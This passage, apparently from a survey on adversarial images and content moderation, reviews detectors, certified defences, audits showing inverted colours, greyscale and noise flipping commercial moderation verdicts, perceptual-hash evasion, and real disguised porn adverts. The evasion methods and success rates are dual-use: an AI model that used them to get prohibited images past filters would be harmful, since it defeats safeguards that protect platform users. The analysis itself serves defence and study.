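| Adversarial training | Same data, same model | Same data, different model | Different data, same model | Different data, different model |
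|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| One strong attack | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| Three attacks, made on one model | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Three attacks, made on all five models | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Training made the detectors much better on familiar data but slightly worse on unfamiliar data. "Different data" here means that the test faces came from a second collection, while the attacker's and defender's models had both learned from the first. The detectors were already much weaker on the second collection, and the figures include images they would have misjudged without any attack. The last two columns therefore measure how the detectors handle unfamiliar pictures more than how they handle attackers who lack the defender's data.

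### Perceptual distance and unseen attacks

If the pixel limit is the problem, a defender can train with a different one. In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed this in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They replaced the pixel distance with

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε

where φ(x) is the list of features that a neural network extracts from the picture. This is the same idea as LPIPS. An edit can now change many pixels by a large amount, provided that the network's features stay similar.

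The tests used five attacks that were not part of the training, including limited recolouring and warping. A model got credit for a photo only if it withstood all five, and by this measure the new training gave more than twice the accuracy of the next best method. Training on one broad set of changes can therefore protect against several narrower ones.

The weakness of this training is its distance measure, LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues found that LPIPS matched people's judgements well in their own viewing study, but it did poorly in the study of camouflaged cars. If turning a jacket blue changes the network's features a lot, the training never includes that edit, however natural it looks.

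Some benchmarks check for such gaps by testing defences against attacks left out of their training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, first published in 2019, includes attacks that add snow or fog in patterns the attacker optimises. Serrano and colleagues ran a smaller test of this kind with three attacks. One, designed for deepfake detectors, succeeded 86% of the time when attacker and defender had the same data and model design. Training on the other two attacks cut this to 36%, and training on all three cut it to about 2%. Training on the other two therefore gave substantial but far from complete protection, even though all three attacks had the same pixel limit.

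### What a certificate guarantees

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no edit in a stated set can change the classifier's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Take an edit that adds the same amount b to every colour value in a photo, with values running from 0 to 1. The defender makes many copies of the upload, brightens or darkens each one by a random amount drawn from a bell curve of width σ, and gives the most common answer. Suppose a share p of the copies get the answer "jacket". If an attacker first brightens the photo by b, the bell curve of random amounts merely slides along by b. Most of the old and new curves overlap, so the share can fall no lower than

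Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |b|/σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. "Jacket" keeps its majority as long as

|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ at 0.2 and p at 0.9, the limit is 0.256, or about 65 of the 255 colour levels. The red jacket could change from (200, 40, 40) to (240, 80, 80), with the rest of the picture shifted by the same amount, and the answer would stay the same. This limit is about eight times the usual pixel limit of 8/255, and it holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the system.

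The guarantee does not cover the blue jacket, because its red falls while its blue rises. It also doesn't cover a filter curve that brightens dark areas more than light ones, or a change to the background alone. Ordinary image files can't store a value above 255, so brightening a white shirt destroys detail, but the calculation assumes that no detail is lost. The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee is very probable rather than certain. If the classifier mislabelled the original photo, the certificate only guarantees that it will keep giving the same wrong label.

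*TSS*, a method from 2021, provides certificates for rotation, blur, contrast and several other changes. Rotation is harder to certify than brightness because rotating a picture means calculating new pixel values from neighbouring ones, and the proof has to allow for the resulting errors. On ImageNet, TSS could guarantee a correct answer under any rotation of up to 30 degrees for 30.4% of photos. Some of the remaining photos may also be safe, but TSS could not prove it.

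*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a certified detector that catches nearly every attack within a limit on straight-line pixel distance. According to the paper, the detector misses some attacks that exceed this limit, as recolouring almost always does.

### Detectors of attacked pictures

A detector gives each upload a score for how suspicious it is and flags any above a threshold. Because nobody knows what future attacks will look like, developers often set the threshold using clean pictures alone. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for instance, sets the threshold so that only a given share of clean pictures, 2% in its example, score above it.

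The best detectors are now very accurate against faint noise. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) describes one built for CLIP. Three small models score the numbers that CLIP produces internally, and the detector averages their scores. It flags an image only if the average is high and a fourth model also flags it. The detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks of a standard type and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 ordinary photos. The fourth model reduced false alarms by 62% and hardly increased the number of missed attacks.

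Older approaches did much worse in the same test. Feature squeezing, which compares the model's outputs before and after simplifying the picture, caught 21% to 37% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%. The test covered only attacks that changed colour values by at most 3/255, and the attacker did not try to fool the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, tested a different kind of edit and a better-informed attacker. Their detector measures how strongly a picture matches 70 general descriptions, covering subjects such as animals, vehicles and food, and how much those matches change when the picture is slightly shifted, blurred or altered in contrast. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked picture scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (guessing gives 50%).

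One of the attacks bends the picture instead of adding noise. The detector's AUROC on this attack was above 99% when it had trained on the same attack, and 90% to 97% when it had trained only on noise. When the attacker took the detector into account, the average AUROC over three attacks was 79% on one set of photos and 84% on another. If the scores for clean and attacked pictures followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 79% would catch about 18% of attacks while wrongly flagging 2% of clean pictures.

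The clearest evidence on generative edits comes from *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the AUROC of three detectors. PGD is a standard noise attack, M3D uses an older type of image generator, and the last two attacks use diffusion models.

| Detector | PGD | M3D | DiffAttack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSAD | 99.9 | 72.7 | 47.0 | 15.1 |
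| SPAD | 98.5 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 99.1 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 |

EPSAD detected adversarial noise almost perfectly but did no better than chance on DiffAttack. On Diff-PGD, it usually rated the attacked picture as less suspicious than the real photo. EPSAD itself relies on a diffusion model, so it may rate pictures from such a model as especially natural.

Wang and colleagues' own detector, Perturbation Forgery, trains on imitation attacks. To make them, it measures the noise from one simple attack, varies the noise's statistics, and adds the altered noise only around edges in the parts of a photo that stand out. Without the restriction to edges, its AUROC on DiffAttack fell from 92% to 52%. The detector also scored 98% and 92% on two attacks that add make-up to faces.

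These are good results, but under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector that scores 92% would catch only about half of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Wang and colleagues also did not include the recolouring attacks in these tests.

*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) presents another detector, which does not need access to the classifier it protects. It relies on CLIP's sensitivity to low-level disturbances such as noise, but a smooth colour change may not contain such disturbances.

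### Four million edited uploads

Even an accurate detector can be of little use when attacks are rare. Suppose that a platform receives 4 million edited pictures a day and that 1,000 of them are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. All these figures are invented. The detector then raises

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 3,999,000 = 950 + 79,980 = 80,930

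flags a day, of which 950 are right, or roughly 1 in 85. At ten seconds per picture, checking them all would take about 225 hours of work every day.

Laboratory tests hide this problem because they contain so many attacks. *CausAdv* (2024) reports that more than 87% of its detector's flags on CIFAR-10 were right (its precision), even though the detector wrongly flagged 10% of clean pictures. With the same false-alarm rate on the invented platform, at most 1 flag in 406 would be right. On ImageNet, the detector wrongly flagged 30% of clean pictures. *AEGIS* (2026) reports a lower rate of 3.8%, which would still produce about 152,000 false flags a day on the invented platform.

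For at least half of its flags to be right, the hypothetical detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 4,200 ordinary pictures. Wan and Yang's detector comes close, at 1 in 3,700. If it performed as well on this platform, each day it would raise about 1,080 false flags and catch nearly all 1,000 attacks. The rarity of attacks therefore doesn't by itself rule out useful detection. But those results are for unedited photos and faint noise, whereas this platform has to tell adversarial edits from ordinary ones.

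Attacks that look like everyday edits are harder to detect because a detector that responds to unusual colours or redrawn textures will also respond to filters and retouching. Raising the threshold to avoid flagging ordinary edits will let more attacks through. If attacks had exactly the same statistics as ordinary edits, any detector would flag both at the same rate, and only 1 flag in 4,000 would be correct, no better than picking uploads at random. Real attacks are probably easier to detect than that.

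Harmless changes affect existing detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) added random noise that did not change the classifier's answers. Its detector, set to flag 1% of clean photos, still flagged about 1% after mild noise, but 12% after strong noise. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that harmless damage does not set off its detector, but its supporting table covers only one type of random noise. Neither result shows how a popular photo filter would affect these detectors.

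Resetting a detector's threshold for a new kind of image can reduce false alarms, but it can also make the detector miss more attacks. When Wan and Yang applied a rival detector to satellite images with a threshold based on ImageNet photos, it flagged 57% of the harmless images. A threshold based on satellite images cut this to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 84% to 29%. Wan and Yang's own detector kept catching every attack on the satellite images without any false alarms, so the trade-off depends on how well a detector's scores separate attacks from harmless images.

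### Judging the content under several views

A platform may need to know only what a picture shows, not whether it is adversarial. It could therefore run its moderation model on several versions of each upload, such as greyscale, blurred, recoloured and cropped ones, and have a moderator review the upload if any version appears to show prohibited content. Malèna, a detector built for images that real offenders had posted, similarly examines separate regions of a picture.

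The moderator could check such a flag by looking at the picture. The platform would also catch prohibited pictures that a filter had accidentally hidden from the model.

This defence is less effective if the model tends to miss the same picture in every version. Suppose the model misses an attacked picture 40% of the time in each of five versions. If the misses were independent, it would miss all five only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If they always coincided, it would still miss all five 40% of the time. A greyscale version should help a great deal against cAdv. But a diffusion edit that redraws the textures and background would affect every version, so the misses would probably coincide much more often.

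An attacker who knows about the versions can also search for an edit that fools the model in all of them:

max_θ min_v L( f( v(T_θ(x)) ), y )

where v runs over the platform's versions. Each added version rules out some edits. Those that remain may be more conspicuous, though a spammer might not care.

Using several versions of each image also has drawbacks. If each version led to a wrong flag for 0.1% of honest uploads, five versions would produce between 4,000 and 20,000 wrong flags a day on the invented platform, depending on how much those flags overlapped. That is well below 79,980, but the 0.1% is invented too, like the other figures. Greyscale also causes errors on ordinary photos, so the model would need training on every type of version. Cropping may also remove the part of a picture that makes it prohibited.

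The platform can average the model's scores over versions of the image with hues shifted all the way around the colour wheel, instead of flagging the image if any single version is flagged. An attacker who shifts every hue by the same amount then barely changes the average, because the set of versions stays the same apart from rounding. But the model can no longer use hue to recognise anything, including skin, and the attacker can still change the saturation.

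The experiments described here do not test this approach on a moderation model, so the argument for it relies on arithmetic and indirect evidence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's results show that comparing versions of a picture helps, at least to find noise. Adding such comparisons to their simplest detector raised the share of attacks caught from 74% to 88%, with 5% of clean pictures wrongly flagged. Processing four versions instead of one increased the time per picture from 13 to 29 milliseconds.

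Whether any of these defences is worth using depends on the platform. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most applications have no immediate need for hardened models, because attacks are unlikely or measures outside the model work better. For example, an upload filter could limit how often an account can resubmit similar pictures, although this would not stop an attacker who prepares images using a substitute model.

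## Audits of commercial moderation services

Platforms usually score new images with a classifier, check them against a list of codes to catch copies of images that moderators have already banned, and have people review the doubtful cases. An edit that fools the classifier may therefore still fail to get an image past moderation, depending on what the platform does with the score.

### How a platform screens an image

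Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a two-stage process. A model predicts whether a post contains, for example, graphic violence. A separate system then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

Companies without their own models can use a commercial service. OpenAI's is free and returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flagged only the first.

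The platform decides what to do with the scores. Suppose it deletes images that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.4 and 0.9 to a reviewer. An edit that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.7 then only delays the deletion, but one that lowers it to 0.1 gets the image published without review. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* describes a similar arrangement, in which customers can request human review when a label's confidence falls within a chosen range, or for a random sample of images.

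A platform doesn't need to judge copies of a known image again, because it can recognise them by their perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the picture changes little. One simple method shrinks the picture to a small grid of grey values and records whether each value is higher or lower than the one before it. A row of 90, 120, 110, 60, 80 gives "up, down, down, up", or 1001. Brightening the whole picture by 20 changes the row to 110, 140, 130, 80, 100, which gives the same code. To compare two pictures, the platform counts the positions where their codes differ and declares a match if the count is low enough. Meta (2022) released a free tool that lets smaller companies find such copies and act on all of them at once.

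Choosing how much two images can differ and still count as a match is difficult. Meta gives the example of a picture with a false health claim, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the claim true. Loose matching removes all three, while strict matching misses the screenshot.

A wrong entry in a list of banned images causes a wrongful removal each time someone uploads the picture. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes a political cartoon that Meta had wrongly added to its list. Meta's system kept removing the cartoon even after users had won appeals, until the case reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions.

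People now make a smaller share of these decisions. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, the company is moving to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently outperform the old ones in tests. People still make the most complex decisions, and they make the final decision when a user appeals against a disabled account.

Companies' own statistics are a poor measure of evasion. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company's technology finds over 90% of violating content in most categories before anyone reports it. But that percentage counts only content that Meta acted on, so it omits prohibited pictures that pass the filter and that nobody reports.

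### Seven simple edits

Outside researchers can measure evasion by sending pictures directly to the services. For *Old Tricks, New Models*, an audit from July 2026, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. They applied seven standard edits: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, conversion to greyscale, inverted colours and swapped colour channels. They had no access to the models' internals and did not use a substitute model.

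Inversion subtracts every colour value from 255, as in a photographic negative. The red jacket from earlier sections, with pixel value (200, 40, 40), becomes turquoise (55, 215, 215). Swapping the red and blue channels gives the blue jacket seen earlier, but also turns the wearer's face light blue.

Alecci and colleagues compared the three services using 1,000 images from a research collection of pornography. They first submitted each image unaltered and kept only those that the service flagged. An edit's success rate is the share of these images that the service accepted after the edit.

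OpenAI's service flagged 912 of the 1,000 images. When the colours were inverted, it no longer flagged 8.11% of these, or about 74 images. The table gives the success rates of the three fixed edits, with the approximate number of images in brackets.

| Edit | OpenAI (912 flagged) | Amazon (962 flagged) | Google (985 flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted colours | 8.11% (74) | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) |
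| Greyscale | 4.17% (38) | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) |
| Swapped channels | 1.32% (12) | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) |

Amazon's 43.97% is striking because the researchers counted an image as unsafe if the service returned any moderation label, so inversion removed every label from 423 pornographic images. Google's service rates each category from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the researchers counted only the top two ratings as unsafe. An image that dropped from "likely" to "possible" therefore counted as a successful attack, although a cautious platform might still send it to a reviewer. The differences between services partly reflect the thresholds the researchers chose.

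Greyscale is the only fixed edit of the three that people commonly use, and it reversed 1% to 4% of the verdicts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that popular photo filters have little effect on a classifier unless someone optimises them. Even so, if a platform relied only on OpenAI's flags, a user who uploaded 100 such images in greyscale could expect about four to get through.

A strong enough blur or noise would hide anything in a photo, so Alecci and colleagues set a minimum for MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 if they are identical. They tested each photo with the strongest blur or noise that kept it above the minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reversed 45.53% of Amazon's verdicts, 31.68% of Google's and 30.37% of OpenAI's.

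With no limit on similarity, salt-and-pepper noise at some strength reversed OpenAI's verdict on all but four of the 912 images. Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, reversed it on all of them, and the two blurs reversed it on 86% and 89%. Some of the altered images may have been too damaged to be useful, so the results with a similarity limit are more informative.

### Differences between kinds of content

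Alecci and colleagues ran further tests on OpenAI's service alone. The service flagged 704 of 3,010 images from the sexual, violence and self-harm categories of a research collection called UnsafeBench, and 1,337 of 11,605 pictures from a collection called Hateful Memes.

| Edit | Pornography | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted colours | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
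| Swapped channels | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service, followed by sexual images, while violent images were mostly the hardest. Evasion rates were higher outside the pornography collection, likely in part because more of the flagged images were borderline. Almost any edit can push an image that scores just above the threshold back below it, whereas an explicit photo may score close to 1 and need a much larger drop.

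The edits changed the verdicts of OpenAI's service on memes, but the meme test can't measure how well the service recognises hate or how easily an edit hides it. Alecci and colleagues present it as a test of content whose meaning depends on both words and picture, but they submitted each meme as an image without separate text. The service always scores such submissions 0 for hate and harassment, because those categories cover only text, so it must have flagged the 1,337 memes for sexual content, violence or self-harm. The researchers left out UnsafeBench's hateful images for this reason but kept the memes.

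### Weak points of the audit

Using each service's own first verdict as the baseline separates robustness from accuracy, which is sensible when companies define prohibited content differently. However, an edit then counts as a successful attack even if the service had flagged the original picture by mistake. This hardly matters for the pornography collection, where nearly all the flags were presumably right, but it could matter a good deal for the memes.

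Alecci and colleagues say people can still recognise the altered content, but they did not ask people to rate it. MS-SSIM is a poor substitute for such ratings, because similarity scores predicted them badly in the SCOOTER experiment. Most viewers could probably tell what an inverted photo shows, but few would take it for an ordinary photo. The audit's highest success rates are therefore for pictures that at best preserve meaning and are not visually plausible. Such pictures may be enough for someone who only wants other users to recognise the content, although their odd appearance could also attract more reports.

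The audit counted flagged images that became acceptable, but not acceptable images that became flagged. A service could therefore score perfectly by flagging every greyscale picture, including old family photos. The audit could have checked for this using the 2,306 UnsafeBench images that OpenAI's service initially accepted. If converting those to greyscale had also produced many false flags, the problem would be general instability rather than a reliable way to hide prohibited content.

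Some of the weaknesses would be easy to fix. Inverting an image twice restores the original exactly, so a platform can check an inverted copy of each upload alongside the upload itself. It can also check the five other orderings of the three colour channels. Each additional copy requires another query and adds false flags, as the previous section explained, but defending against a fixed edit is much simpler than defending against an optimised recolouring.

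The audit also does not show how the newest models would perform. OpenAI based its moderation model on GPT-4o, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, and released it in September 2024. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), from two months before the audit, still lists that version and gives accuracy figures for text but not for images.

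Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with large general-purpose models does not by itself make moderation secure. Their results support this, since OpenAI's service also failed. But the results cannot show whether such models help, because Amazon and Google do not disclose enough about how their services work.

### Cloud detectors in 2019

Simple edits already worked seven years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba. They collected 100 images each of pornography, violence and politicians, whom some of the services flag as sensitive. For each service, they kept only the images it recognised, which left small sets. Google's service recognised only 30 of the violent images, and Baidu's only 32.

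Five simple edits together had a success rate of about 100%, largely because Li and colleagues kept strengthening some of them until they worked. Greyscale, which has no strength to adjust, gave more varied results. On pornography, it never fooled Baidu's or Alibaba's service, but it succeeded on 4% of images at Google, 11% at Amazon and 22% at Microsoft. On violent images, it succeeded on 84% at Baidu, or about 27 pictures.

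The rates for pornography were lower in 2026 than in 2019, at under 2% for Amazon and about 1% for Google. The services have probably improved, but the comparison is rough because the 2019 test used fewer than 100 images per service, all reduced to 224 by 224 pixels, and defined success differently.

Li and colleagues also tried more careful attacks that changed only pixels belonging to the person. They found those pixels with a segmentation model and used the service's scores to choose which to alter. These attacks needed fewer than 3,000 queries per image, and more than half needed no more than 1,000. The researchers ran all their experiments within the companies' free allowances. A query limit would therefore have to be fairly low to stop such an attack, and the simple edits needed no queries at all.

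Cleaning the images before detection had mixed effects. A median filter cut the success rate of salt-and-pepper noise on pornography from 100% to 8% at Amazon and 7% at Alibaba. It made no difference at Google and Microsoft, because the attacker could compensate with heavier noise. At Alibaba, the same filter raised the success rate of Gaussian noise from 3% to 42% and of greyscale from 0% to 22%, presumably because it also smoothed away details that the detector relied on. A platform that adds a filter against one edit should therefore test it against other edits too.

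### Gaps that need no attack

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the baseline performance of safety classifiers. They labelled about 10,000 real and AI-generated images as safe or unsafe in 11 categories, then tested five conventional classifiers and three general vision-language models. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe images found and has a maximum of 1.

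Average scores were close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but much lower for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, missed 14% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless pictures in that category. The best conventional classifier for hate missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Both missed some neo-Nazi symbols, including swastika tattoos, so someone posting such an image might not need an adversarial edit to avoid detection.

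Two commercial filters also scored much lower on UnsafeBench's test images than on a collection of pornography. Google's SafeSearch fell from 0.997 on the pornography to 0.515 on UnsafeBench, and Microsoft's filter fell from 0.988 to 0.475. Part of the drop is due to coverage, since SafeSearch has no category for hate. A pornography test like the one Alecci and colleagues used to compare services therefore tests them on the content they handle best.

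Ordinary-looking style changes also caused errors. Qu and colleagues took 17 real photos that conventional classifiers had correctly flagged and remade each as an oil painting and as a grid of smaller pictures. They discarded any versions whose content had changed. Accuracy generally fell as the painting style became stronger and the grid finer, although nobody had optimised the images to fool a classifier. The test shows that such errors occur, but it used too few photos to estimate how common they are.

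Larger models resisted faint noise better than the five conventional classifiers. A standard attack with white-box access, changing pixels by less than three colour levels out of 255, left the classifiers right on at most 0.3% of the images they had first judged correctly. Two open vision-language models were still right on 47% to 71%, but another attack cut one of them, InstructBLIP, to 16% on real photos. Qu and colleagues then trained the other, LLaVA, on their labelled images, without any attacked ones, and its average accuracy under attack and random noise rose from about 70% to 95%. The training may have helped by moving the model's answers further from the borderline. The test did not include recolouring or other visible edits.

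### Hiding copies from a perceptual hash

A hash can identify a banned picture even if a classifier would now misjudge it, but hashes have weaknesses too. In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) made small changes to photos that greatly altered their hashes. They searched for the altered photos on four image search engines, which use similar codes to find copies.

They used 50 face photos that had already appeared on many websites. The table shows how often the first ten results included a true match.

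| Search engine | Original photo | Altered photo |
|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 96% | 36% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% |

Hao and colleagues call the attack fully successful on both TinEye and Bing, but Bing had already failed to find two thirds of the unaltered photos. On Yandex, the attack instead filled the results with unrelated pictures.

The attack relies on the attacker having much more time per picture than a search engine does. A search engine has to compare each query with billions of pictures, so its hash must be quick to compute and can only roughly approximate human perception. The attacker can use a better measure of what people will notice. Combining several hashes did not prevent the attack. In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues matched pictures by five methods at once, but an attacker who took all five into account still kept the original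 out of the top five results every time.

These rates come from search engines and do not carry over directly to a platform's list of banned images. A platform also has a classifier. A change small enough for people to overlook leaves the prohibited content visible, so the image would have to evade the classifier as well. Neither Hao and colleagues nor Alecci and colleagues tested images against both a list and a classifier.

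### Harmless photos that look forbidden

A filter can also make the opposite error by blocking an innocent picture. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) causes this error deliberately to protect people from commercial AI image editors, which let anyone upload a stranger's photo and ask for a humiliating or misleading version. These editors check the uploaded photo first and, if it appears to break the rules, refuse to edit it whatever the instruction. The owner of a photo can therefore protect it by adding faint noise before posting it, so that the check mistakes it for sexual content.

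MIRAGE calculates the noise using several openly available models and relies on it also working against the companies' hidden filters. In tests on 148 images in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image refused to edit 100% of the treated images, Google's Gemini 88.5% and xAI's Grok 94.0%. Four earlier protection methods, which try to disrupt the editing itself, worked on 2% to 14%. A different noise attack, aimed at OpenAI's public moderation service, triggered refusals on at most about 4% of images, so the editors were not refusing everything.

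At the level used in the main test, the protective noise left visible blemishes on some photos. Halving the noise on a set of 48 photos of people lowered the refusal rate from 100% to between 75% and 90%, and halving it again lowered the rate to between 17% and 50%.

Unlike much of the faint noise in earlier tests, this noise lost little or none of its effect on those 48 photos after JPEG compression, mild blur or a simulated screenshot. Nasery and colleagues had included compression and similar changes when calculating the noise. Converting the photos to greyscale reduced the refusal rate to between 77% and 90%. A determined abuser could use public models to reverse the noise. When the researchers did this, refusals fell to about 6% to 11%, though it also damaged the photos. An abuser can also avoid the companies' checks altogether by running an open image editor at home.

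Grok's refusals varied considerably between early and mid-June. Nasery and colleagues suggest that unannounced updates may have caused this. People who treat a photo today therefore cannot know whether it will still be protected next month, and they cannot withdraw copies that others have already saved.

An attacker could use the same technique to get innocent images blocked, a risk that Nasery and colleagues do not discuss. The attacker could add the noise to a news photo or a campaign poster and circulate the altered copy. People who reposted it might have their posts removed or their accounts penalised. The attacker would have to get others to share the altered copy, since the noise does not affect copies already in circulation.

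A hash list could remove that obstacle. If a platform automatically added the falsely flagged copy to its hash list of banned images, the original would probably match it, because the two look almost the same. The system would then remove the original wherever it appeared, much as Meta's system kept removing the cartoon. Platforms can prevent this by having a person check each image before it goes on the list.

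It is unclear how well the attack would work on a social network, because the tests covered only the input checks of image editors. Even OpenAI's public moderation service differs from the filter in its own editor. Nasery and colleagues argue that companies accept some wrongful refusals because producing harmful content would be worse for them. This helps people who want to protect their photos, but it would also help someone trying to censor a picture.

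### Review beyond the first verdict

Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies in their 2019 study and say they received "very active and positive acknowledgements". They do not say what the companies changed. Alecci and colleagues report no replies from OpenAI, Amazon or Google.

Their main recommendation is to treat a moderation service as one layer among several. A platform should combine different signals, regularly test its filters with realistic edits and send uncertain or high-risk cases for further review. In its guide, OpenAI already tells developers to treat scores as signals rather than "an automatic blocking decision", and suggests using them to queue content for human review.

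Review queues work better against false flags than against evasion. A reviewer who sees a photo treated with MIRAGE can tell at once that it is harmless, but a prohibited picture with a very low score never enters the queue. Alecci and colleagues report verdicts rather than scores, so readers cannot tell how many of the 74 inverted images would have fallen within a platform's range for review and how many would have passed unseen.

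Random checks do not depend on the classifier's score. If reviewers looked at 1% of all accepted images, each of the 74 would have a 1% chance of being checked. If one account uploaded them all, the chance that reviewers saw at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52%, and they could then examine the rest of the account. But an attacker who spread the images over 74 accounts would usually lose at most one or two of them, and reviewers would spend nearly all their time on harmless pictures because prohibited images are rare among accepted uploads. User reports do not depend on the classifier either, but they come only after someone has seen the picture.

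## Images that real offenders have posted

Researchers chose the edits used in the audits, so the results show what gets past a moderation service but not what offenders do. Detailed field evidence comes from pornographic adverts on Chinese social media. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined 4,042,698 images from 2018 and identified 4,353 as disguised adverts. These images were adversarial, but people could easily see the edits.

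### Adverts on Tieba and Weibo

Each advert combines a sexual picture with a way to reach the seller, such as a web address, a messaging account or a QR code. Most promoted pornographic videos, websites or apps, but a few promoted gambling or drugs. Both platforms, the forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo, prohibit explicit images. The advertiser therefore needs a picture that gets past a filter but still appeals to viewers.

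From March to July 2018, a program repeatedly visited the 150 newest posts in each of Tieba's 63 most active forums to save images before moderators deleted them. It collected 3.8 million images. In July and August, it collected another 229,000 from comments under popular Weibo accounts, where spammers like to post. About 1 in 1,100 of the Tieba images and 1 in 240 of the Weibo images were disguised adverts. These rates don't describe either platform as a whole, because the program visited the busiest places.

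### How Malèna finds a disguised advert

Advertisers have to keep their contact details and at least some sexual content visible, so Yuan, Tang and colleagues built their detector, Malèna, around these two features. It first discards every image in which it finds neither text nor a QR code. A second model then outlines each person in the remaining images. Malèna cuts out each person and classifies each cut-out separately, using the three colour values of every pixel and a fourth value that marks whether the pixel belongs to the person. Noise or stickers elsewhere in the picture therefore affect the result less.

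If any person in an image looks explicit, Malèna sends the whole image to four existing detectors: services from Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and an open model from Yahoo. It reports the image as a disguised advert only if at least one of the four accepts it.

The cut-out classifier at first had trouble with pictures of athletes, because they also show a lot of skin. Adding 35,000 pictures of athletes, body parts and clothes to its harmless training examples raised its AUROC from 72% to 94%.

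For the final test, the researchers labelled 250 disguised adverts and 250 other images by hand. Malèna flagged 233 images, of which 212 were adverts, a precision of 91%. Its recall, the share of adverts it found, was 85%. In 26 of the 38 adverts it missed, it did not detect the text. The images it wrongly flagged included comics, pictures of athletes and close-ups of hands and feet.

The precision figure doesn't apply to the crawl, because adverts made up half the test images but only about one in a thousand of the crawled ones. In the test, Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of 250 other images, or 8.4%. At that rate it would have flagged about 340,000 harmless images in the crawl, but it flagged only 4,353 images in all, so those 250 test images must have been much harder to classify than the average upload. Yuan, Tang and colleagues describe over 4,000 of their finds as confirmed, but don't explain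 how they confirmed them.

### Noise, stickers and rotation

The researchers sorted the disguises into seven kinds.

| Disguise | Images | Share of the 4,353 |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2,130 | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 1,517 | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 1,083 | 24.9% |
| Blur | 829 | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 160 | 3.7% |
| Overlaid texture | 132 | 3.0% |
| Transparency | 46 | 1.0% |

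The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several disguises, and 816 had at least three. "Changed colours" includes greyscale and hue shifts. Recolouring, the subject of many laboratory papers, was therefore rare in this collection, while noise that anyone could see was common.

These shares partly reflect the habits of a few groups. The three largest campaigns produced 56% of the images. The largest, which promoted at least seven sexual apps, produced 1,325 images (30%), and 1,238 of those were variants of a single picture. If that campaign had chosen to recolour its picture, the shares would be quite different.

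An advertiser who makes over a thousand variants of an image has more chances to get one past a classifier, and a perceptual hash of one variant may not match the next. Other spammers reposted the same image. One was posted 4,171 times by 251 users, and a list of banned images would have stopped exact copies after the first.

The QR codes may be a sign of more careful work. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 codes, but the scanner in WeChat, the messaging app that customers were likely to use, could read them. The advertisers may have designed the codes to work in WeChat and fail in the other scanner, or WeChat's scanner may be better at reading damaged codes.

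### Why the detection rates look so low

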